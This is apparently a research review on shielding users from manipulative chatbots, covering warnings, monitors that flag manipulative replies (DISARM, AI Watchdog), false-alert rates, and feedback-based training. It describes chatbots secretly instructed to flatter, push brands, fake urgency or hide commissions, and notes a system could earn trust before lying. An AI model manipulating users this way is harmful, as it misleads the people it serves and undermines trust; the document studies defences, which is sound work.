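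A better test would use questions with known answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which conversations with AI changed people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for conversations with other people. Researchers could assign one AI to argue for the right answer and another to argue for a wrong one. Both should argue equally hard, because otherwise people might only be reacting to pressure. A third AI could set out the evidence without taking a side, as an ordinary assistant might. Participants shouldn't know which AI they are talking to.

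The share of honest AIs matters too. Researchers could vary it, as Altay and colleagues varied the share of true news when they tested media-literacy tips.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Showing that a warning affects people's responses to honest and manipulative AIs differently takes about four times as many people as showing an effect of the same size for one kind of AI. Ruling out a small loss of honest help takes even more. In the example with 5% manipulation, even a warning that halved the harm would stop being worthwhile if it reduced the benefit of each honest conversation by more than about a quarter of a point. With about 500 people in each group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could estimate the effect of their label to within about 2 points either way. Estimating it to within a quarter of a point would take roughly 30,000 people per group, which is more realistic for a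 company testing a warning on its own users than for a university survey.

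## Alerts that flag manipulation during an AI conversation

A general warning covers everything an AI says, but an alert can apply to a single reply. A separate program, called a monitor, reads each of the AI's replies, labels any that seem manipulative and shows the user why. Suppose a travel chatbot lavishly praises one hotel and barely mentions a better one nearby. The monitor could flag that reply but not the chatbot's directions to the station, so the user would know to doubt the recommendation and could still follow the directions.

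Alerts only work if the monitor flags the right replies. Two experiments from 2026 tested alerts on people, one with alerts taken from the chatbot's own plans and the other with alerts from a detector that used only the conversation.

### DISARM: alerts based on the chatbot's own plan

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Americans to get advice from a chatbot on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money into risky decisions.

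About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Participants could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, and an explanation of how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other participants talked to the same chatbot without these alerts.

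Everyone rated how true a statement about their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The ratings of people without alerts moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden aim, while the ratings of those with alerts moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

People who saw the alerts also rated the chatbot much lower. On a seven-point scale, their trust in its good intentions averaged 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the other group, and their rating of its reliability averaged 3.23, compared with 4.78. The gap was smaller for its ability (4.09 compared with 5.09). The lower ratings were deserved, because the chatbot was trying to mislead the participants.

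It is less clear whether they should also have lost trust in other AI systems. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the hidden aim and repeated some questions about AI assistants in general. The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, before the conversation and after this debriefing.

| AI assistants in general... | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
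| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| Give advice I would act on without checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Trust fell in both groups, though the small drop on the "best interests" question among people without alerts could easily be due to chance. Only on that question did the alert group lose significantly more trust than the other group. So talking to one bad chatbot, or learning about it afterwards, made people a little more suspicious of chatbots in general, and the alerts may have added to this. Being less willing to act on advice without checking it may not be a bad thing.

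Every participant met a manipulative chatbot, so the study can't show how users would treat an honest one, or what they would do after a false alert. It also can't show whether people doubted the flagged replies in particular, because the opening notice warned them about the chatbot in general. The alerts also revealed the chatbot's possible aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's influence just by showing people its instructions, so the notice and the revealed aims might explain much of DISARM's effect. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so they can't tell which ones mattered.

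The chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took the labels for its alerts from that plan. A monitor run by anyone else would normally see only the finished text. Smith and colleagues also tried labelling replies from the text alone and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and reached a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. An AI model reached 0.01 to 0.11 with them.

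A better model might do better, but it can't match the right answer if people disagree about what that is. Some of the evidence may also be missing from the text. An enthusiastic hotel recommendation can read the same whether the chatbot has compared the hotels fairly or its operator earns a commission on one of them.

### AI Watchdog: alerts from a working detector

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a monitor that did have to work from the conversation. Their 150 American participants planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot and then used it to research a presentation about social media. Each person received 28 replies, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to use one of five manipulative patterns in 10 of them:

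- Flattering the user
- Favouring one brand or product
- Claiming human memories or feelings
- Slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised
- Encouraging something harmful, such as putting clients' names in the presentation

After each of these replies, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's recommendation. Some had read a briefing about the five patterns beforehand, and some of those had also written their own example. Others got alerts during the conversation from a cartoon dog that barked, named the suspected pattern and asked a question about the reply. One alert group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before continuing.

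| Help people received | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts they had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. The size of that difference is uncertain because each group had only 30 people. A rough calculation from the spread of the results puts the reduction between 8 and 28 percentage points. The briefings lowered the figure by about 12 points, which narrowly missed significance, so they may work too. The study is too small to show whether alerts work better than a briefing.

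Following a recommendation wasn't always a mistake either. In the flattery condition, the chatbot complimented the user's taste and then made a suggestion that could have been good. The choice of hotel is clearer evidence, because the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people with no help chose it, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the alerts, so the alerts seem to have led to better decisions in this case.

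Participants also made choices after ordinary replies. If people with alerts also rejected more of the suggestions in those replies, that would mean they had just become warier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report the results for these choices.

### Why people resisted manipulation without reporting it

Participants could click a flag on any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the 10 manipulative replies. People with dismissable alerts flagged 4.3% of these replies, about the same as people with no help (3.7%). They also didn't report noticing more manipulation when asked afterwards, even though they had followed fewer of the recommendations. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

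This may be partly because someone who has just watched a dog bark at a reply has little reason to flag it again. The alert's question may also have led people to reconsider their choice. A user who compares two hotels' prices and ratings can pick the better one without deciding whether the chatbot was manipulating her.

People can also notice manipulation and still go along with it. Aboshi, Thomas and Moshfeghi call this the "recognition-behaviour gap" in *The ethics of psychological manipulation in adversarial conversational AI*. Participants in the AI Watchdog experiment flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories or feelings more than any other pattern (14%), yet followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with them. Following them may be reasonable, since a chatbot that falsely claims to remember the smell of bread in Paris may still recommend a good bakery.

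Participants followed the chatbot's favoured brand only 29.3% of the time, the lowest figure for any pattern. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that having two named options made the slant easier to examine. An alert may therefore help most when people have something to compare.

DISARM users also rarely confronted the chatbot about its motives, doing so in fewer than 5% of their messages. They argued against its claims in 28% and showed no resistance in about 40%. Those who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further towards its aim. But this doesn't show that arguing protected people, because those who were already hard to persuade may have argued more.

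### How often an alert is right

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and a monitor catches 90% of these but flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 20 are manipulative and the monitor catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest replies. The user sees 67 alerts, and 18 of them (27%) are correct.

The same monitor would look far better in an experiment with plenty of manipulation, as this table shows.

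| Share of replies that are manipulative | Correct alerts per 1,000 replies | False alerts per 1,000 replies | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 36%, as in the AI Watchdog experiment | 324 | 32 | 91% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The most common severe problem, a risk of leaving the user with distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. But this measure covers harm that nobody intended and leaves out milder manipulation. Flattery and product bias are probably much more common, so the base rate depends on what the monitor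 counts as manipulation.

Real detectors have often raised more false alerts than the one in this example. AI Watchdog's detector matched the researchers' script on 92% of replies when they chose it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. In the group with dismissable alerts, it caught about 87% of the manipulative replies and flagged about 23% of the others. If only 2% of replies were manipulative, a detector with those error rates would raise about 17 correct alerts and 222 false ones per 1,000 replies, so only 7% of its alerts would be correct. The chatbot sometimes failed to follow the script, so the script is an imperfect standard, but human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the replies that were meant to be ordinary.

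Earlier tests on conversations between people had similar problems:

- In *MentalManip* (2024), the AI model GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, or 35%. The GPT models tended to mistake swearing and other rude language for manipulation.
- In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024), GPT-4o caught 95% of manipulative dialogues, and 74% of the dialogues it flagged were manipulative. That sounds good, but about two-thirds of all the dialogues were manipulative to begin with. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 72% of the harmless ones.
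- In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (2024), a new prompt for GPT-4 reduced missed cases by 30.5% but increased false alerts by 14.6%.

These models are old, and a newer system shows that much lower error rates are possible. The scam detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations. It wrongly flagged 5 of 76 (6.6%) harmless conversations that resembled scams, and had the most trouble with those where someone texted a wrong number and kept chatting. Scams may be easier to detect than subtle manipulation, because they usually lead to a request for money or personal details.

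Labelling chatbot replies has been harder. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an AI classifier labelled persuasion strategies in chatbot replies. It missed only two, but 37 of its 106 labels were wrong. Even a correct label wouldn't always justify an alert, since honest replies use persuasion strategies too.

A likelihood ratio measures how much an alert should change the user's mind. For the monitor in the example, it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so an alert is strong evidence of manipulation even though most alerts are wrong. For AI Watchdog's detector, it is about 4. For GPT-4o in the 2024 test, it is about 1.3, the same as for an emotional appeal in the earlier example, so a user would learn very little from its alerts.

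Even so, a monitor whose alerts are usually wrong can do less damage than a general warning. If the user in the example ignored every flagged reply, she would lose 49 honest replies and avoid 18 manipulative ones. This would be worthwhile if a manipulative reply did at least 2.7 times as much harm as an honest one did good. A general warning that reduced the influence of every reply equally would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least 49 times the good, because there are 49 honest replies for every manipulative one. With AI Watchdog's error rates, the harm would have to be about 13 times the good for ignoring flagged replies to be worthwhile.

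### When the monitor is mistaken

That calculation assumes that users believe false alerts. The best evidence that they often do comes from systems that flag false claims, which is a slightly different task from flagging manipulation.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it also labelled 4 of the 20 true headlines false and gave uncertain answers on another 13. Belief in true headlines fell by almost 13 percentage points when ChatGPT labelled them false. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its answer was uncertain, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true.

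Overall, the AI fact-checks didn't improve discernment, but human-written ones did, mainly by raising belief in true headlines by about 16 points. Current AI models would make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT 3.5, but the experiment shows how a confident mistake can turn people against accurate information. It also suggests that confirming a sound reply may help users as much as flagging a bad one, so a good monitor could do both.

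In a smaller study, *Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched short videos, once with a smartwatch that buzzed at false claims and once without. The researchers controlled the watch and included deliberate errors, so it was right 87.5% of the time. On a seven-point scale, belief in false claims averaged 2.38 with the watch and 3.92 without it. Belief in true claims was about the same either way.

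When the watch wrongly buzzed at a true claim, though, belief in that claim fell by about 1 point, while belief in the other true claims rose by about 1.5. When the watch failed to buzz at a false claim, belief barely changed, so people didn't seem to treat silence as proof that a claim was true. These estimates are rough because they come from only 31 responses to false alerts and 14 to missed false claims.

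A label such as "possible flattery" might do less damage than "false", because it leaves open whether the advice is good. But some users may still reject the advice.

The monitor could also be used to manipulate users. A company could build one that flags its competitors' recommendations and ignores its own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to check monitors as well as chatbots. They also want monitors to run on the user's own device, because a monitor has to read every message and could identify which users are easiest to influence. Their prototype ran on a server, but they chose a model that anyone can download so later versions could run locally.

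### How people come to ignore alerts

Someone who reads 50 chatbot replies a day would see three or four alerts from the monitor in the example, and usually only one would be correct. After a few weeks, she might dismiss alerts without reading them, including the one about her savings.

Research on computer security warnings suggests a real risk that people will ignore alerts about manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Vance and colleagues, who found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, although changing its appearance slows the decline. They also cite a study by Jenkins and colleagues, in which people were more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted them in the middle of a task, and much less likely to disregard one that appeared at a quieter moment.

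In early interviews for DISARM, users found a permanent panel of detailed information overwhelming and thought that repeated warnings could become a burden. Smith and colleagues therefore designed the final version to interrupt people once and then show small tags that they can open or ignore. But both DISARM and AI Watchdog were tested in a single session of about half an hour, which is too short to show whether people would keep paying attention to the alerts.

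The simplest way to reduce false alerts is to raise the monitor's alert threshold. In the example, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 2% of honest replies, instead of 5%, for most of its alerts to be right. It would then probably miss more manipulation, so a designer might keep a lower threshold for high-stakes requests.

### Making people answer before they continue

Another way to stop people from ignoring alerts is to make them respond, which researchers call cognitive forcing. It interrupts people who might accept an AI's answer automatically, for example by making them write down their own judgement before they see the answer or explain their decision before they continue.

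Cognitive forcing has had mixed results in experiments. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations did, in tasks where people made one decision at a time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which three kinds of cognitive forcing didn't reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent.

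In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who had to answer each alert followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, while people who could dismiss the alerts followed 53.7%. The difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that requiring an answer made the alerts less effective. But there was no sign that it helped either, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that people who had to answer would do best. They suggest, but didn't test, that writing an answer may have distracted people from the chatbot's reply, or that people used their answers to justify what they already wanted to do. Some people may also have typed a word or two just to get past the alert, since any text was accepted.

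Making people stop and think can also discourage them from acting on good information. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) describes an experiment with 1,668 people, some of whom had to judge whether a headline was accurate or give reasons before deciding whether to share it. Those people shared fewer true and false headlines, but the drop was larger for false ones, so a smaller proportion of what they shared was false.

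How much the alerts burden a chatbot user depends on how often the monitor is wrong. With the monitor in the example, she would have to answer 67 questions per 1,000 replies, 49 of them about honest advice. That is hard to justify for restaurant suggestions, but it may be reasonable to make her stop and answer a question before she sends money to someone she has never met.

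## Training with true examples and feedback

Alerts only help while a monitor is running. Practice could improve people's own judgement so that they need less help, but only if they find out when they were wrong. A general warning doesn't provide that feedback. If a man reads that chatbots can be manipulative and then ignores good advice, nobody corrects him, and he may believe the warning protected him.

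In a practice exercise, trainees would judge each message and then learn whether it was honest. If some of the messages are honest, trainees can find out when they have been too suspicious. They could get full marks by rejecting everything if all ten messages were manipulative, but only half marks if five were honest, so they would have to look for real differences. They would also see what honest messages look like.

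Learning those differences should improve his discernment, though feedback could also just make him more or less trusting.

### Adding feedback to inoculation games

*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*, a similar game in which players spread disinformation during a small community's election. The research team included some of the games' developers.

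In the first experiment, 191 people rated 12 tweets, nine misleading and three real, then played *Bad News* and rated 12 new tweets. Half of them learned after each new tweet whether it was real, whether their rating was right, and which manipulation technique it used. A week later, everyone rated the original tweets again without feedback. The feedback group's ratings of misinformation fell 0.56 standard deviations more than those of people who had only played the game, and its ratings of real news rose 1.03 standard deviations more.

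These effects are large, but participants in the exercise received praise only for answers near the ends of the seven-point scale. Giving more 1s and 7s can widen the gap between ratings without improving discernment.

The second experiment, with just over 300 people in the United Kingdom, compared three kinds of feedback. The table shows how each kind changed ratings after a week, in standard deviations, compared with playing the game alone.

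| Feedback after each tweet | Misinformation | Real news |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, and the technique used | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.41 |
| Right or wrong, and the ideal rating (1 or 7) | −0.71 | +0.74 |

Showing people the ideal rating had the largest effect, but Leder and colleagues acknowledge that it rewards black-and-white thinking. Naming the technique didn't help, perhaps because guessing the technique distracted people from judging whether the tweet was reliable. The simplest feedback provides the most convincing test here, and it still had a moderate effect a week later.

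The participants in the other four experiments had come to the games on their own. Before the final test, they judged four or five practice headlines and got feedback on each. One misleading headline was "Chipping imminent? Microchip company sets up office in 'Big Pharma's hometown.'" In the *Harmony Square* exercise, players who called a real headline misleading got a warning not to be too skeptical, because "sometimes a headline is just a headline".

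The next table shows how ratings changed from before to after the game, in Cohen's d. The last column gives the reported effect of feedback on AUC, the measure of discernment from signal detection theory.

| Game | Players | Misinformation | Real news | Gap between them | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square*, no feedback | 257 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.02 | – |
| *Harmony Square*, feedback | 302 | −0.16 | +0.57 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
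| *Bad News*, no feedback | 960 | −0.32 | −0.19 | 0.07 | – |
| *Bad News*, feedback | 930 | −0.24 | +0.15 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| *Bad News*, feedback, standard test headlines | 419 | −0.15 | +0.17 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| *Bad News*, feedback, *Harmony Square* headlines | 882 | −0.12 | +0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Without feedback, both games lowered trust in real news. With feedback, trust in real news rose, but ratings of misinformation fell less than without it. The exercise therefore helped mainly by making players less suspicious of true stories.

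The evidence for gains in AUC is weaker than the gaps suggest. The gain was not statistically significant with the standard test headlines (p = 0.13) and was barely significant in the larger *Bad News* comparison (p = 0.04). Much of the wider gap in those two experiments may come from players becoming more trusting or using the scale differently.

Leder and colleagues also couldn't assign these players at random. Instead, they switched the exercise on and off for weeks at a time. In the experiments in the last two rows, every player got feedback, so there was no group without it for comparison.

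They argue that critics have exaggerated the harm done by the games, because players still trust a true headline whose rating drops from 6.5 to 6 out of 7. They add that a short exercise can easily reverse the effect. The table supports that claim, at least when players rate headlines minutes later.

### Practice without a game

Leder and colleagues always combined feedback with a game, so they couldn't tell whether practice works by itself. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) tested that with 282 Americans in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*. Inductive learning means learning a category from examples instead of rules, and it has helped people tell apart bird species and the work of different painters.

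Two groups judged 21 true and 21 fake headlines in mixed order and found out after each one whether they were right. One of these groups did a more game-like version of the task, with brighter colours, a progress bar, badges and a chatty narrator. A third group played *Bad News*, and a fourth had no training. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines, half of them true.

Average AUC was 0.81 in the group with the game-like version and 0.79 in each of the others. The data were about 38 times as likely if training made no difference as if it did. Practice may have helped people judge individual fake headlines. Both practice groups rated 15 of the 18 as less reliable than the untrained group did, while *Bad News* players did so for 8, but these differences were only marginally significant. The game features didn't make practice more appealing. Only 43% of people said they would replay the game-like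 version, compared with 69% for the plain one, perhaps because players got the badges no matter how badly they did.

Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suspected that 42 headlines were too few. Another possible problem is that the training headlines showed which outlet had published them but the test headlines didn't, so anyone who had learned which outlets to trust couldn't use that knowledge in the test.

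The follow-up training was longer and worked better. Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,135 Americans in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*. Trained participants first studied 32 headlines labelled true or false, in groups of eight that were all true or all false, which should help people notice what true headlines have in common. They then classified 32 more in mixed order, with feedback, which should help them notice how true and false headlines differ. None of the headlines named a source.

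| Experiment | AUC without training | AUC with training | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Third | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The combined effect on discernment was small (0.24) but similar to the 0.20 they report for combining an inoculation video with an accuracy prompt. Training also made people answer "false" more often (d = 0.43). In the first two experiments, this seems to be a side effect of better judgement, because belief in false headlines fell and belief in true ones didn't clearly change.

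In the third experiment, trained people rated false headlines about 0.44 points lower on a six-point scale, but they also rated true ones about 0.15 points lower. Although their discernment improved, the training would do about six times as much harm as good if only 5% of the headlines they saw were false and a point lost on a true headline mattered as much as a point lost on a false one.

In a further study, people saw and classified a similar number of headlines, but without labels or feedback showing which were true. They became more skeptical but no more discerning. The study had no control group, but it suggests that practice works because people learn the right answers.

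Both sides of the argument about *Bad News* have now found benefits from feedback, which is more persuasive than another positive result from only one side. But the benefits are modest, and the best evidence for them comes from tests taken right after training.

### Choosing the practice examples

Designers first have to choose the share of true items. A realistic set would teach little about falsehoods, because a set of 64 items with 5% false would contain only about three false ones. A half-and-half set has plenty of both kinds, but it could leave learners too suspicious in ordinary life. Someone with a d′ of 1.09 who has learned to favor neither answer would reject about 35 of the 50 false messages in every 1,000, along with about 280 of the 950 true ones.

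One solution is to start with equal numbers of true and false examples and then move to sets that are mostly true, so that people first learn to tell the two apart and then learn how much to trust. Trainers can also tell learners how common falsehoods are, if that is known. Both ideas follow from signal detection theory, but none of these experiments tested them.

The true items should include some that look suspicious, so that learners see that the warning signs they were taught also appear in honest messages. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite an analysis of 141,208 COVID-19 headlines from reputable outlets, in which 52% evoked negative feelings and only 18% were neutral. Some of the false items should also be calm, so that learners don't treat a calm tone as proof of honesty.

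In a University of Southampton project on AI-generated images, each block of practice will focus on one feature that either does or doesn't help people spot them. For example, people tend to think well-proportioned faces are human, but these are more likely to be AI-generated. A block on emotional language could work the same way, with feedback showing learners how little it reveals.

The order of the headlines may also matter. In the second 2026 experiment, headlines got harder during training and people saw their scores fall, which may have discouraged them. The third experiment began with the hard headlines and had a larger effect, but Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

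### Making the lesson last

A test right after practice can't show whether the learning lasts. Thirty-one days after the second 2026 experiment, trained participants were no better than untrained ones at judging headlines or telling real websites from fake ones. The training had barely worked in the first place, so this was a hard test of whether its benefits last. Leder and colleagues did find benefits after a week, but they measured them on tweets that participants had rated before the game.

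Help from an AI doesn't necessarily teach people a skill either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced false beliefs but didn't build lasting discernment. A good delayed test would therefore use new items and give people no help.

Booster sessions might slow the loss of the training's effects. Leder and colleagues cite research in which the effects of inoculation faded without regular rehearsal, and faded quickly when people had no practice exercise right after the lesson. But if people mostly learned suspicion the first time, boosters could preserve that too, so they also need to include true items and feedback.

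### When the clues stop working

Learners may pick up quirks of the practice set instead of a useful skill. If all the true headlines come from news agencies and all the false ones from fact-checking websites, learners might notice that the true ones are shorter, or that the false ones mention celebrities, and do well on a test built the same way. A stricter test would use different topics and sources, and falsehoods that no fact-checker has examined. The 2026 experiments used new headlines and left out sources, but fact-checkers had already debunked all the false headlines.

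AI-written falsehoods make this problem worse, because the people who produce them can remove the clues that others have learned to look for. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, teaching people to look for flaws such as a sixth finger has had limited success, partly because AI images now have fewer of them. Training on broader qualities, such as symmetry and expressiveness, worked much better. But the researchers tested it on faces from only one kind of generator and don't yet know whether it works on others.

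The same is true of text, since a liar can ask an AI for a plain, factual tone. People may also make little use of the clues. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people who got the full briefing on persuasion techniques named a technique in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% for people who got no briefing.

Feedback can at least correct wrong ideas about AI. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. People who got feedback after each pair became better at picking the human passage. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident, and feedback largely corrected this.

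Spotting AI writing won't help people judge a chatbot's advice, though, since the chatbot writes both the good and the bad replies. People also learn to judge appearance from examples more easily than they learn to judge truth. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite an effect as large as 1.82 for training on AI-generated faces, about six times their best result for headlines. They point out that people need some knowledge of vaccines to judge whether vaccines contain microchips, and that practising on other headlines won't teach them this.

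### A short lesson on AI advice

The lesson below applies these ideas to a chatbot. Learners see ten replies and decide whether each is sound or manipulative. They can press a "check" button to see what they would find if they looked it up, and they get feedback after every answer.

| What the user asks about | The chatbot's reply | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The last train home | Gives a time and links to the timetable | **Sound.** The timetable agrees. |
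| Chest pain spreading to her arm | Tells her to call an ambulance immediately | **Sound.** These can be signs of a heart attack, so the urgency is justified. |
| Where to keep her savings | Calmly recommends one account and omits a similar one that pays more | **Manipulative.** The chatbot's owner earns a commission, which the reply hides. |
| Stopping her epilepsy tablets | Warns that stopping suddenly could cause a dangerous seizure, and tells her to ask her doctor first | **Sound.** The warning is frightening because the risk is real. |
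| Adding up a spreadsheet column | Gives a formula | **Sound.** It works on a copy of the file. |
| Buying a vacuum cleaner | Recommends a brand, mentions its main fault and suggests a cheaper one | **Sound.** Independent reviews agree. |
| Renewing a subscription | Says the discount ends in ten minutes and she will regret missing it | **Manipulative.** The discount has no deadline. |
| What to do after her dog dies | Offers sympathy and explains the choices, with prices | **Sound.** The sympathy doesn't push her towards the expensive choice. |
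| Her business plan | Says bluntly that it will lose money, and shows which figure is wrong | **Sound.** The figure is wrong. |
| Cooking with rice and eggs | Suggests egg fried rice | **Sound.** |

Three of the sound replies are emotional and one of the manipulative ones is calm, so learners can't tell them apart by tone alone. They learn from the feedback when they have trusted a manipulative reply or rejected a sound one.

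In a lesson with eight sound replies and two manipulative ones, someone who trusted every reply would score eight out of ten, so a single score would be misleading. Learners should instead see how many sound replies they accepted and how many manipulative ones they caught. They should also know that the lesson probably contains more manipulation than they will usually meet.

Experiments with headlines support this design's mix of true and false examples and its feedback after each answer. Applying those findings to AI advice is extrapolation. The emotional but honest replies, the note about how common manipulation is, the "check" button and the two-part score are also extrapolations.

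Ten replies are also probably too few. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) suggests that its ten practice trials with feedback may not have been enough for people to learn from their mistakes. The 2026 headline training used 32 false examples, and a learner would need 16 lessons like this one to see as many manipulative replies. Starting with a longer, evenly balanced set would make more sense, followed by this lesson with new replies a week and a month later.

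Even then, a learner who saw the third reply outside the lesson would have to look up the savings rates herself to tell that it was slanted.

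## How honest AI systems can earn trust from cautious users

An honest chatbot can't help a cautious user who ignores its advice. People trained to resist manipulation must still work out which replies to trust, but designers can make that easier. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that rejecting correct AI advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice, although researchers have studied the first problem less.

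### Measuring appropriate reliance

To measure appropriate reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. They count only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first, because otherwise nobody can tell which of them the person relied on. Two rates then describe what people do:

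- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

A single figure for how often people follow an AI can hide how well they judge when to follow it. Suppose a woman disagrees with a chatbot on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the chatbot is right on 80 of them. With perfect judgement, she would switch to the chatbot's answer on those 80 and keep her own on the other 20.

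| | Switches to correct advice | Keeps a correct answer against wrong advice | Times she follows the chatbot | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before a lesson** | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 86 | 78 |
| **After, if she is only warier** | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70 | 70 |
| **After, if she judges better** | 68 of 80 (85%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70 | 86 |

After either lesson she follows the chatbot 70 times instead of 86, but she gets eight fewer answers right after one lesson and eight more after the other. The result also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it were right on only 20 of the 100 questions, becoming warier would raise her score from 42 to 55.

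In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies and argue that people's ratings of how much they trust an AI don't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven of the studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple AI classifier. Some also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations raised the rate of switching to correct advice from 29.6% to 38.9%, while the rate of keeping a correct answer hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%).

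The same figures show that people could barely tell good advice from bad without explanations. They switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. With explanations, they seem to have judged the advice a little better, switching 38.9% of the time when it was right and 30.6% when it was wrong, but the improvement was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

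### Learning from a chatbot's track record

People might learn which chatbots to trust by using them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against the student's own answer, which was right for about half of the students.

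On the fifth question, 95% of students switched to the chatbot's answer if it had told them the truth on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had misled them on half, and 61% if it had misled them on all four. Students were already unsure of their own fifth answer, so about 40% might have switched by chance. They had learned something from the chatbot's record, but most still believed it after it had misled them every time.

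Jones and colleagues report that when people got feedback showing the right answers, consistently accurate chatbots persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently inaccurate ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a good record gave honest chatbots no advantage.

A good record can also help a system deceive people. After four accurate conversations, the chatbot persuaded 96% of the students when it argued for a false answer in the fifth. A manipulative system could likewise answer everyday questions accurately and then lie about an investment. Even when a system is honest, a short record is weak evidence of its accuracy. Five correct answers in a row are only about 2.4 times as likely from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time as from one that is right 80% of the time.

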